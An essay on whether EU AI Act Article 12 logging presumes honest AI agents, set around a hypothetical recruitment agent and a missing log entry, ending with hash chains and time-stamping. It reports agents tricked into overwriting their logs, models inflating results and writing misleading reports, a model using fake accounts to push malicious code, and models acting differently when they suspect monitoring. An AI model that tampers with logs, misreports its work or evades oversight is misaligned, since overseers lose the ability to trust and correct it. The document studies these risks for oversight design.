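- **Fabrication:** an entry describes something that did not happen, or did not happen as stated.
- **Later rewriting:** an entry changes or disappears after the logger has written it.
- **Slanted selection:** every entry is true, but the choice of entries gives a false impression.
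- **Observed behaviour:** the entries are true and complete, but the system acted as it did because it treated the situation as a test or as monitored.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes similar problems in research. Researchers can invent numbers, edit logs after an experiment, or run an experiment many times and report only the best result. The usual logging tools offer little protection because the researchers control them. Keita and Homan focus mainly on deliberate deception, but each of the five problems can arise without it.

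The simplest explanation for the missing sixtieth rejection is that the harness didn't log it, perhaps because it crashed or its memory was full. If the agent can run code, it might also have sent the rejection with a short program of its own after the mail tool returned an error. The harness would then have logged "ran a program" instead of "sent a rejection", and a search for rejections would miss the entry even if nobody meant to hide anything.

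Fabrication would more likely produce the opposite discrepancy. Suppose the harness writes "sent" as soon as the model requests an email, without waiting for the mail service's reply. If the service then refuses one message, the log will show 60 rejection emails when only 59 went out. This is a programming mistake and requires no intent. Fabrication could also hide the original gap if somebody noticed it and added a sixtieth entry with a guessed time. That entry might look normal. Keita and Homan illustrate this by showing readers two tables of experimental results, asking them to pick the real one, and then revealing that both were made up.

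If the log was rewritten later, the harness wrote all 60 entries and one was then removed. A person might delete an entry to hide a rejection, but an entry can also be lost without any intent to hide it, for example when a clean-up script removes duplicates or an agent deletes old files to free storage. Sequence numbers would help narrow down the cause. A gap would suggest that an entry once existed or that the harness failed while saving it. Continuous numbers would suggest that the harness never created the entry, unless somebody had renumbered the file. Cryptographic techniques such as hash chains can make later changes detectable.

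Slanted selection is harder to recognise, because every log is selective. For example, the recruitment agent's log might keep only messages that the mail service accepted at the first attempt, and the sixtieth might have gone out on a retry. An end-of-day report that "59 rejections went out without error" would then be true but would omit the sixtieth. The engineer who set the filter may only have wanted a shorter log. Where people do have a motive to mislead, invention may be less common than slanted selection. Keita and Homan cite a meta-analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once, while up to 33.7% admitted to other questionable research practices.

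How an agent behaves when observed could undermine the provider's defence, though it cannot explain a missing entry. The provider might show that in 500 test runs every email had a matching entry. Those logs could be accurate, but the defence would still fail if the agent always used the proper mail tool when it treated its situation as a test and took shortcuts otherwise. The agent need not be planning to deceive anyone, because training alone can make a model respond differently to situations that look like tests.

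The five problems affect different qualities of a log. Fabrication damages accuracy, omission damages completeness, and rewriting damages integrity, which here means only that entries have not changed since the logger wrote them. Slanted selection can leave all three intact if the omitted events fell outside the provider's logging criteria. Observed behaviour always leaves all three intact, so no improvement to the log would remove that problem.

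### Systems that can reach their own logs

A conventional hiring classifier is a fixed program that turns an application into a score. It has no access to its log. Other software runs the classifier, receives the score and writes the entry. The classifier may score people unfairly, but it cannot omit an entry, change earlier ones or record a better result than it produced. If the log is wrong, an investigator needs to check only the surrounding software and the people who run it.

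An agent that can edit files could change its own log if the log is a file it can access. According to Pirch and colleagues, most OpenClaw-style agents keep a simple log file that lacks the protection operating systems give their logs, and malicious extensions or tools can overwrite it. In many of these agents, the model, the tools and the code that manages files also run at the same level of trust.

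The researchers tested four popular agents with different designs: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the minimal Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. They installed each agent on its own virtual machine and reset the machine before every test. One test checked whether an outsider who could send messages to the agent could do more with its log than add entries. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

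The attack succeeded against OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but failed against Nanobot. The researchers used monitoring programs in the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, to find out what had happened on each machine. They did this because they considered the agents' own replies less reliable, and because an agent's later actions could have undone the attack's effects.

In these attacks, outsiders manipulated an agent, mostly under its recommended default settings. The results do not show that a model would alter its log without such a prompt. But the attackers had no direct access to the machine or its files, so they relied on the agent's access. An agent that acted on a misunderstanding or on its own initiative could use that access in the same way. When the researchers repeated their attacks on IronClaw with two other models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, the models carried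 out most of them without objection. The outsiders who could manipulate a recruitment agent include applicants, because the agent has to read their documents.

File access therefore makes the AI system a possible cause of the gap in the case of the sixtieth rejection. An investigator could rule out a classifier, but with an agent they first have to establish what it could write to that evening, and the log itself may not be a reliable source for this.

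### How agents have misreported their work

The 2026 evidence that agents give misleading accounts of their work is more about their reports and stated reasons than their log files. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one of the clearest cases, an instance of slanted selection in an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that could match a recent human invention they had not seen. Each model received 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors, the chips normally used to train AI.

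Neither model came close to the human method's gain. After a correction for slower training, the part of Sol's method that counted achieved 15% of that gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes produce a higher score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training).

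The final write-ups gave a different impression. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some measurements, while Sol's did not mention them. Both described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out what mattered. They cannot say how far the omissions reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

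A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a similar discrepancy. Its write-up did not mention the human invention, which was probably in its training data, or any other earlier work as the basis for its method. The record of its actions showed that it had searched the code for the invention's abbreviation. In each case, the researchers could correct the model's account because they had a fuller record. An employer that kept only the recruitment agent's daily summaries would have no such record to correct them with. The experiment covered a few models and a single research problem, so it cannot show how often agents mislead in ordinary work.

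Stated reasons can be unreliable too. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

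UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The fake accounts show that outside records are not necessarily independent of the model. Messages from such accounts would be real evidence that something was posted, but the people who appeared to have posted them did not exist.

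Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

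A transcript of such a run may reproduce the model's reasoning word for word without soundly explaining the attack. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

Developers also measure their models' honesty themselves and publish the results in system cards, which are safety reports on individual models. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found large reductions in important omissions, invented inputs and misleading claims by the model about its own actions. A lower average rate is encouraging, but it does little to help an investigator decide whether one disputed entry is accurate. The summary also reports that Anthropic's researchers regularly found internal signs of concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when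 its written reasoning showed none.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### When a model treats its situation as a test

Much of the evidence about how an AI system behaves comes from tests, which models increasingly recognise. A model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test, whether or not it is one. To judge how useful logs of real use are as evidence, one would therefore also need to know how often the model mistakes real use for a test.

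Even if the harness saves every word a model writes, the log may not show that the model suspected it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and, in about 29% of transcripts, found signs that the model suspected a test but did not write this in its scratchpad, where it sets out its reasoning.

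*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, describes how Anthropic has also tried to measure whether the suspicion affects behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. A model might have acted more cautiously because it suspected a test, or more recklessly because it thought nothing was real, as the reasoning of Mythos 5 suggests.

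*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. Even with full transcripts, experts can disagree about why a model's behaviour changed. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the July scenario. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

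Test awareness makes the logs of ordinary use more important. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rest less on pre-release tests and more on staged release, live data from deployed systems and incident handling. If the recruitment agent behaves well because it treats every logged action as monitored, the log still describes its behaviour correctly. But it would be a mistake to assume that the agent behaves equally well when its actions aren't logged.

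Reruns are open to the same doubt. An investigator might restore the agent's settings from the evening of the 60 rejections, submit the same applications and find a log entry for every email. But the model may treat a repeated batch of old applications, with no employer waiting for the results, as a test. The rerun would then show how the agent behaves in a test, and the investigator would still have to rely on records from the evening itself.

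## The argument that Article 12 presumes an honest system

An investigator who relies on the log from the evening of the 60 rejections also relies on the recruitment agent not having distorted it. This dependence is the basis of an argument about Article 12 itself:

1. Article 12 logs serve oversight by letting people reconstruct afterwards how a system functioned.
2. A reconstruction from a log can be no better than the log's accuracy and completeness.
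3. The Act lets the system, or software that the system can affect, write the log, and it requires no other writer.
4. Some high-risk systems can affect what their logs contain.
5. No other duty in the Act closes this gap.

It follows that, where a system can affect its log, oversight through the log presumes that the system does not distort it.

Parts of this argument appear in earlier work. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, observe that Article 12 requires recording but does not name the records that would settle a claim about an agent, or who must write them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly assumes that people can draw a clear boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among defined roles. They do not list an undistorted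 log among these assumptions. The fifth premise and the conclusion are inferences from the Act's wording that neither work makes.

In EU product law, a presumption is usually a rule about proof, like the presumption of conformity for products that follow a harmonised standard. Here, "presumes" means more loosely that oversight depends on a condition the law does not secure. It does not refer to what lawmakers believed. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before agents were in wide use, and lawmakers may never have considered the question.

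### Three meanings of "honest"

An honest system could be one that has no intention to deceive, one that produces accurate and complete records, or one that is unable to influence its record. These properties can be called sincerity, reliability and separation. They often come apart:

| Case | Intention to deceive? | Accurate and complete log? | Able to influence the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier scores applications, and another program logs each score correctly | No | Yes | No |
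| The same program logs the wrong times because its clock is faulty | No | No | No |
| An agent could edit its log file but never does | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent deletes log entries while freeing storage | No | No | Yes |
| An agent deletes an entry to hide a mistake | Yes, if agents can have intentions | No | Yes |

Separation lets an investigator rule out one possible cause of an error, but it does not guarantee a correct log, as the faulty clock shows.

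An AI system can also make false statements without intending to deceive. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business, and Claude proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nothing in the account suggests that Claude was trying to gain anything. If a harness had copied such a statement into a delivery log, the entry would have been as false as a deliberate lie.

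The second premise concerns reliability, because it ties the value of a reconstruction to the quality of the log. The third and fourth concern separation, which the Act does not expressly demand and some systems lack. According to the fifth, no other duty supplies separation or an outside check on reliability. The conclusion is that oversight presumes reliability. No step involves sincerity, so the argument does not require AI systems to have beliefs, goals or intentions, and it would apply equally to a simple clean-up script that deletes the wrong lines.

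Gaps that an agent causes in a log differ from ordinary software errors, which every product law has to tolerate, because they can cluster around the events that an investigator most wants to examine. If the harness loses 1% of entries at random, any particular disputed email has a 99% chance of being in the log. Now suppose that the harness never loses an entry, but the agent sends emails through a program of its own whenever the mail tool returns an error. The log would be complete on most days, but it would lack a proper entry for every email sent through that program, and those are the emails most likely to have skipped an approval step. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to hide anything.

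### What the log is for and what it can recover

The Act also provides for oversight by means other than logs. People must be able to watch a high-risk system and stop it while it runs, and the provider's monitoring may use complaints and other outside data. A distorted log would therefore damage one of several means of oversight. This limits the first premise, so the conclusion covers only oversight through logs.

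For agents, however, the other instruments are weaker than they appear. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the oversight rules in Article 14(4) naively assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that they can feasibly halt or reverse its actions. They also consider the deployer's duties thin, because the provider must design oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to implement complex ones. An employer that does the minimum will probably learn what its recruitment agent did by reading the log later.

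The European draft standard on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, ties oversight to the log even more closely. It bases traceability under Article 12 on logs "automatically generated by an AI system", and its definition includes no other record to check them against.

The second premise is true of reconstructions from the log alone, and it should be stated that way. Without that limit, it may seem wrong to an experienced investigator, who would never work only from a log. The missing rejection came to light because an applicant had the email. With that email and the mail service's own records, an investigator might reconstruct the evening far better than from the agent's log alone. But Article 12 does not require anyone to keep those other records or compare them with the log.

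It needs a second qualification, because a flawed log can still answer some questions. If an entry records 14:03 for an email sent at 14:02, an investigator can still establish that the email was sent. But when the answer depends on an event that the log omits or misstates, no analysis of the log can recover that answer.

### Who may write the log

Article 12 does not specify which component should write the log. VDE reads it as requiring "internal logging mechanisms", which is narrower than the text. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the ISO draft, allows the logging component to be internal, such as part of the software that runs the model, or an external service, such as an audit module. According to a note in the draft, neither the component nor the log storage needs to be part of the AI system.

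None of these texts requires a component that the system cannot influence. Requiring an external logger would not ensure separation either, because separation depends on what the agent can reach, regardless of where the system's legal boundary lies. A provider could sell the model, the harness and a sealed logging program as a single product. In law, that AI system would write its own log, although the model could not alter it. An employer could also send all entries to an outside service but leave the service's administrator password in a folder that the agent can read.

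Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, take a similar approach to Article 15. They interpret it as requiring an assessment of each component, and then of the whole system based on those results. Applied to Article 12, this method would mean checking whether each component, including the model, the harness and every tool, can change the log. Nolte and colleagues do not extend the method to Article 12, but nothing in that article prevents a provider or an authority from doing so.

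A lawyer for the provider would probably answer that lawmakers deliberately left out any mention of a separate logger. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that they chose to regulate AI systems rather than architectural patterns so that the definitions would not need revising whenever designs changed. On this view, Article 12 sets the required result and lets the provider choose how to achieve it, so it already requires a separate logger for any agent that cannot achieve appropriate traceability without one.

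This is a good answer, and a court might accept it. An agent that can erase any entry arguably does not "enable the recording" of relevant events in any useful sense. But nobody outside the company has to raise the point before sale, because the maker of the recruitment agent decides what level of traceability suits the product and certifies its own compliance. The third premise therefore holds for express duties, but an implied duty is possible and has not been tested.

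Work on agent security does not presume that the agent can be trusted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the agent that plans a task as "not an inherently trusted decision-maker", so its proposed actions must pass a check of identity, delegated authority, policy and the origin of the content that led to them. *Right to History* classes the agent, its tools and the network as untrusted, and trusts only the recorder, the hardware and the cryptography. This design does not defend against a person with full control of the machine, so an employer with that control could still alter a log that its agent could not. The Act does not specify which components a provider may trust to produce the log.

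### Which systems can affect their logs

The fourth premise covers only "some" systems, and there may be few of them. A credit-scoring model that returns a number has no access to its log, so the argument does not apply to it. If most high-risk systems are narrow classifiers of this kind, Article 12 works for most of them much as lawmakers would have expected, apart from ordinary faults in the surrounding software.

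Many agents also fall outside the high-risk class. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by what they do. Besides recruitment agents, the high-risk ones include accounting agents that assess creditworthiness and customer service agents that are part of credit or insurance decisions. They do not list the high-risk rules among the legal triggers for coding agents and sales agents.

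The argument therefore concerns a minority of high-risk systems, but it holds as long as some exist. Their number matters more for the choice of remedy. The introduction to the ISO draft points out that logging has drawbacks and can slow a system down. Requiring a second logger for every classifier would add to those drawbacks and do little to help investigators.

A provider might also object that it can deny the agent permission to write to the log file. The fourth premise is then false for file access in that deployment. But the agent could still influence the log by acting through a route that the logger does not cover, or by producing a false sentence that the logger copies exactly.

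Configuration can also change after sale. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a deployer's choices of tools, permissions and operating environment shape how an agent performs, although the Act requires comparatively little of deployers. The provider might ship the recruitment agent with no access to its log. If the employer later lets the agent tidy a shared folder where the harness stores the log, the agent gains access to the log without any change to the product's code.

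### Whether another duty closes the gap

The fifth premise is the easiest to challenge, because a single adequate duty elsewhere in the Act would defeat it. The simplest candidate is the provider's liability. The Act imposes its duties on companies and people, so if the recruitment agent's logging is defective, the provider is responsible and may be fined, whatever the agent did. That gives the provider a good reason to build a log that the agent cannot affect. On this view, the law can work without an honest system as long as the provider is responsible.

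But liability works only if somebody discovers the problem. The rejected applicant could produce an email that was missing from the log. Suppose instead that the agent gave an application 71 points, later lowered the score to 41 for no good reason, and logged only the 41. The applicant would have no record of the 71, and the provider would probably have no reason to look for it. Liability also requires a breach, and one missing entry may not be a breach, because Article 12 concerns the system's ability to log events.

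Moving the responsibility to the provider also changes less for an outsider than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues treat the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, since either could have left out an entry. An applicant or authority with only this party's log must rely on both the agent and the team. Oversight would then presume an honest company as well as an undistorted log.

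#### Risk management and quality management

Article 9 is a more promising remedy. It requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's lifecycle and to address known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) derives a minimum list of AI-specific risk sources from Articles 9 to 15. The list includes insufficient traceability of the system's functioning, which comes from Article 12(2). Researchers have shown that outsiders can get several popular agents to overwrite their logs, so a provider could hardly call this risk unforeseeable.

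Article 9(3) limits the risk management process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this limit because it may leave out harm from behaviour that no provider anticipated. The limit does little to excuse a provider from addressing risks to the log, though, because where to store the log and which components may write to it are ordinary design decisions.

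A provider could find a better excuse in Article 9, which is about harm to people, because an editable log does not injure anyone by itself. The European draft on logging, following the draft on risk management, counts threats and vulnerabilities to the AI system as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. An authority could reply that an unreliable log lets discrimination continue for longer and reach more applicants. That seems right, but the log then only aggravates a harm, and a provider can easily rate that effect as minor.

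Nolte and colleagues explain that Article 9 also allows some risk to remain after the provider has taken its measures, provided that this risk is acceptable. A provider could therefore judge the risk from an editable log acceptable, document that judgement and leave the log editable. It must revisit the judgement using monitoring data, but some of these data may come from the same log. If the agent's detours never appear there, the provider will see no reason to change its judgement.

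Article 17 requires a written quality management system that includes, among other things, procedures for testing and validation, procedures for keeping records, and a framework that assigns responsibilities. A careful provider could use this system to require a monthly comparison between the agent's log and the mail service's records. The article does not mention such a comparison, and weaker procedures would also fit its wording. For example, a reviewer who checks the format of 50 sampled log entries would catch damaged entries in the sample but would miss any entry that the harness never wrote.

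Testing before sale would work better, because the provider could compare the number of emails that arrive with the number in the log. This would expose many programming mistakes, but it would miss an agent that bypasses the log only outside tests.

#### The accuracy requirement in the ISO draft

The ISO draft contains the most direct answer to the argument. Clause 6.1 requires providers to design and configure logging functions so that they generate logs "accurately representing such events". Clause 6.4 covers monitoring the logging component for anomalies. The European draft incorporates content from the ISO standard, so these requirements could become part of the official route to compliance. A provider that follows them could fairly say that its log does not depend on trusting the agent.

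The accuracy requirement covers only "such events", meaning the events the provider has selected as relevant. It also concerns the design of the logging functions, and even a well-designed logger can record only what reaches it. If the agent sends an email through its own program, the entry "ran a program" is accurate but doesn't mention the email. Monitoring the logging component would help if the component crashed or began to write unusual entries, but the component keeps working normally when an email bypasses it.

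The draft does describe a further check, ensuring that log data are accurate, complete and free from tampering. But this check is optional, because the draft lists it among the processes that logging "can include". Even the mandatory clauses bind only providers that choose to follow the standard.

#### Agents that cannot comply at all

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, the Act would keep such agents off the market whether or not they are honest, and the argument would be unnecessary for them.

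This protection depends on recognising that an agent is untraceable. An agent with a chaotic log would fail the test, but one with a tidy log that omits its detours could pass because it would look traceable.

Nannini and colleagues point to another possible remedy in the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. They infer that any standard for agents with tools will have to address limiting the agents' privileges in the architecture, outside the generative model. If the final standard denied agents write access to their own logs, compliant agents could no longer alter stored entries, which is the most obvious way to influence the record. They could still act through unlogged routes or make false statements that the logger copies.

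### Whether a system can fall under its own security duty

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks in which "unauthorised third parties" exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. An applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to delete log entries is such a third party. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a comparable attack, in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details and code. Paragraph 5 does not list logs among the things it protects, but an applicant who gets an agent to delete entries has altered the system's use.

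The wording fits badly if the agent deletes an entry without outside instruction. Paragraph 5 describes an attacker and a system that needs protection from the attacker, and the same agent can hardly be both. A third party is ordinarily a person or organisation not already involved, whereas an AI system has no legal personality and is the product the provider supplies. "Unauthorised" is also awkward, because the employer gave the agent access to the files.

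Three broader readings are possible, and each has a weakness. The first relies on the last item in paragraph 5's list of what technical solutions must address where appropriate. Most items are attacks, such as data poisoning, but the last is "model flaws". A trained tendency to work around a failing mail tool could count as a flaw with no attacker involved. The weakness is that two papers interpret the item as involving an attacker. Nolte and colleagues consider the term vague and argue from its context that it means flaws that enable somebody to exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities, and *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* lists the item as "exploitation of model flaws".

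Another reading would treat the agent as an insider. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests that providers ask which "internal and external threat actors" they have identified. Internal actors are normally employees, but a provider could add the agent to the list. That would be sensible security practice, but as a legal interpretation it goes beyond the Act's text, which the same paper paraphrases as protection against unauthorised third parties.

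The broadest reading borrows from the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyberthreat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely affect information systems or people, whether the cause is deliberate or accidental. That definition would easily cover an agent that deletes its own log. Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI Act splits this concept artificially, yet treats systems certified under the Cybersecurity Act as meeting its own security requirement, as far as the certificate covers it. This helps certified systems, but it does not clearly widen the duty of a provider that never seeks a certificate.

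Paragraph 4 suits the problem better. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and it applies even when there is no attacker. Nolte and colleagues consider this stricter than the plain "resilient" in paragraph 5, perhaps because providers have more control over internal faults than over attacks. The ISO draft defines an error as a discrepancy between an observed or computed value or condition and the true or specified one. Under that definition, a log that shows 59 rejections on an evening when 60 went out contains an error, whatever the cause.

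Paragraph 4 adds that providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup plans. A second record of the agent's emails arguably counts as redundancy, although the paragraph does not give that example. The recital explaining the provision, as Gardhouse and colleagues quote it, also covers "harmful or otherwise undesirable behavior" that results from a system's limitations.

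The main obstacle is that robustness protects performance, which the Act defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The recruitment agent could score applications and send rejections flawlessly even if its log was wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults and largely excludes cases where an agent pursues its goals in unintended ways.

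Attributing real intentions to agents would make it harder to bring their conduct under Article 15, although the argument itself does not depend on whether agents are sincere. Nolte and colleagues assign unintentional causes to paragraph 4 of that article and deliberate acts by third parties to paragraph 5. If an agent could hide an action on purpose, its conduct would be deliberate but would not come from a third party, so neither paragraph would clearly apply. An authority can avoid this problem by treating every mismatch between the log and the events as an error within the system, without asking what, if anything, the agent intended.

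On that approach, the provider could face a large fine. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, gives the same maximum fine for breaching that article as the Act sets for breaching the logging duties. Under Articles 9 and 15(4) together, an authority could ask the maker of the recruitment agent why the agent can write to its own log, and reject a poor answer. Neither provision expressly requires the provider to keep a second record, so the fifth premise is true only if it means that no other duty plainly requires one.

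## What tamper-evident logs prove and what they cannot

If an authority asks why the recruitment agent can write to its own log, the provider might answer that the log is tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who checks it can detect a later change. Cryptographers worked out how to build such logs in the 1990s, and several recent designs for agents use the same methods. These methods work and need few resources, but they protect an entry only after the logger has written it.

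To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below treat the 59 rejection entries as a separate log and leave out the 200 scores.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that the function be easy to compute and that nobody be able to find two different inputs with the same hash in any realistic amount of time. Changing "14:02" to "14:03" in a log entry produces a completely different hash.

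If the harness stored a separate hash beside each entry, somebody could still delete an entry together with its hash. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one. With eᵢ for entry number i, H for the hash function and || for joining two pieces of data, the rule is:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

The chain starts from an agreed value h₀, such as a row of zeros. The hash h₁ depends on the first entry, h₂ on the first two, and h₅₉ on all 59 entries and their order.

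Suppose a forger changes the score in entry 20 from 71 to 41. An investigator who recalculates the chain from the beginning will get hashes that match the stored values for the first 19 entries but not for entry 20. The forger could also replace the stored h₂₀, but h₂₀ is part of the input to h₂₁, so the mismatch would move to entry 21. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate all 40 hashes from h₂₀ to h₅₉.

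A bare hash chain is easy to rebuild because the formula is public, the entries are in the file, and a computer can calculate 40 hashes in a tiny fraction of a second. An investigator who has only the rebuilt chain will find no error in it. The chain therefore exposes accidental damage and careless edits but gives little protection against an agent that can run code and overwrite the whole file.

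### Signatures and keys that change

Making part of the calculation depend on a secret can stop a forger from rebuilding the chain. With a digital signature, the logger uses a private key to sign the latest hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A rebuilt chain ends in a different h₅₉, so the old signature doesn't match it, and a forger without the private key cannot make a new signature.

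Anyone who has both the chain and the signing key can still rebuild the chain and sign it again. If the harness keeps its private key in a folder that the agent can read, the signature offers no protection against the agent. For experiment logs, Keita and Homan require an independent service with no stake in the outcome to hold the signing key, because a researcher with the key could sign any result.

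Many machines have to write logs while they are out of contact with a safer machine. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a scheme for this situation in 1998. It uses a message authentication code, a check value that only somebody with the secret key can calculate. In slightly simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Before logging begins, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, A₁.
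2. The logger adds an entry to the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the latest hash.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, so A₂ = H(A₁), A₃ = H(A₂) and so on.
4. It erases the old key beyond recovery.

Anyone with A₂₀ can calculate A₂₁ by hashing, but nobody can reverse the hash to recover A₂₀ from A₂₁. An intruder who takes over the harness after entry 40 will find A₄₁ but none of the earlier keys, so they cannot produce a valid code for an altered entry 20. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can calculate every key and check every entry. The scheme also encrypts each entry with a key derived from the current A key, so the intruder cannot read the earlier entries either.

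The intruder can still delete entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent this, and that prevention requires a medium nobody can overwrite, such as a paper printout. But their scheme makes deletion detectable. A finished log must end with a closing entry, and an intruder who deletes entries 30 to 40 lacks the old key needed to write one after entry 29. The trusted machine detects the deletion only when the two machines next communicate.

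Syslog-ng, a widely used logging program, uses similar methods. Its secure mode ties each entry's key to a sequence number. According to Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page*, the program also keeps a running authentication code for the whole archive in a separate file, to expose missing entries. An email that never reaches the logger does not advance the program's counter, so the counter would stand at 59 after the day's rejections.

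No scheme of this kind protects entries written after the takeover, because the machine then writes whatever the intruder wants. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a mailing-list message in which Kelsey warned that such logs depend on the logging machine being "honest when the logs are written". Kelsey was writing about computers in general, two decades before anyone applied Article 12 to agents, but oversight through Article 12 logs depends on a very similar condition.

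This limit matters more for agents than for the machines Schneier and Kelsey had in mind. They assumed that a machine would normally work properly for some time before an outsider took it over, which left a stretch of trustworthy entries to protect. An agent with access to the logging software may have had it since the first entry, in which case there are no earlier trustworthy entries for forward integrity to protect.

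### Time stamps and outside checkpoints

A checkpoint is a dated copy of the latest hash, kept by someone outside the log keeper's control. Suppose the harness sends h₅₉ to an outside auditor at 20:00. If the employer or the agent later edits entry 20 and rebuilds the chain, the new h₅₉ will differ from the auditor's copy. This works even if the forger has every key, because the forger cannot change the auditor's copy. The auditor needs to store only 32 bytes and never sees the applications.

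A single checkpoint shows that something has changed, but not where. If the auditor had received a hash after every tenth entry, h₁₀ would still match and h₂₀ would not, so the auditor would know that the change was somewhere in entries 11 to 20.

Haber and Stornetta developed the idea to establish when somebody had created a document. Inventors traditionally used laboratory notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages, which are hard to alter without leaving signs. Digital files lack this protection. A time-stamping service could keep a dated copy of every document, but it would then see private material and need a lot of storage. Sending the service only a hash of each document solves both problems, but does not stop a dishonest service from issuing a false date to help a client.

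Their first solution links the certificates in a chain. Each certificate includes information from the one before it, and clients keep their own certificates. The service cannot insert a back-dated certificate between two existing ones, because other clients already hold those two. It would have to fabricate a separate chain, long enough that even the most suspicious checker would give up before reaching the end.

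The other solution uses the document's hash to pick witnesses from a public list, and each witness signs the date. If one participant in ten were corrupt and each stamp needed ten witnesses, a forger would have to try about ten billion hashes, on average, to find one that picked only corrupt witnesses.

According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has the longest-running chain. Photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current hash circled in the *New York Times*. A newspaper makes a good checkpoint because nobody can recall and reprint all the copies.

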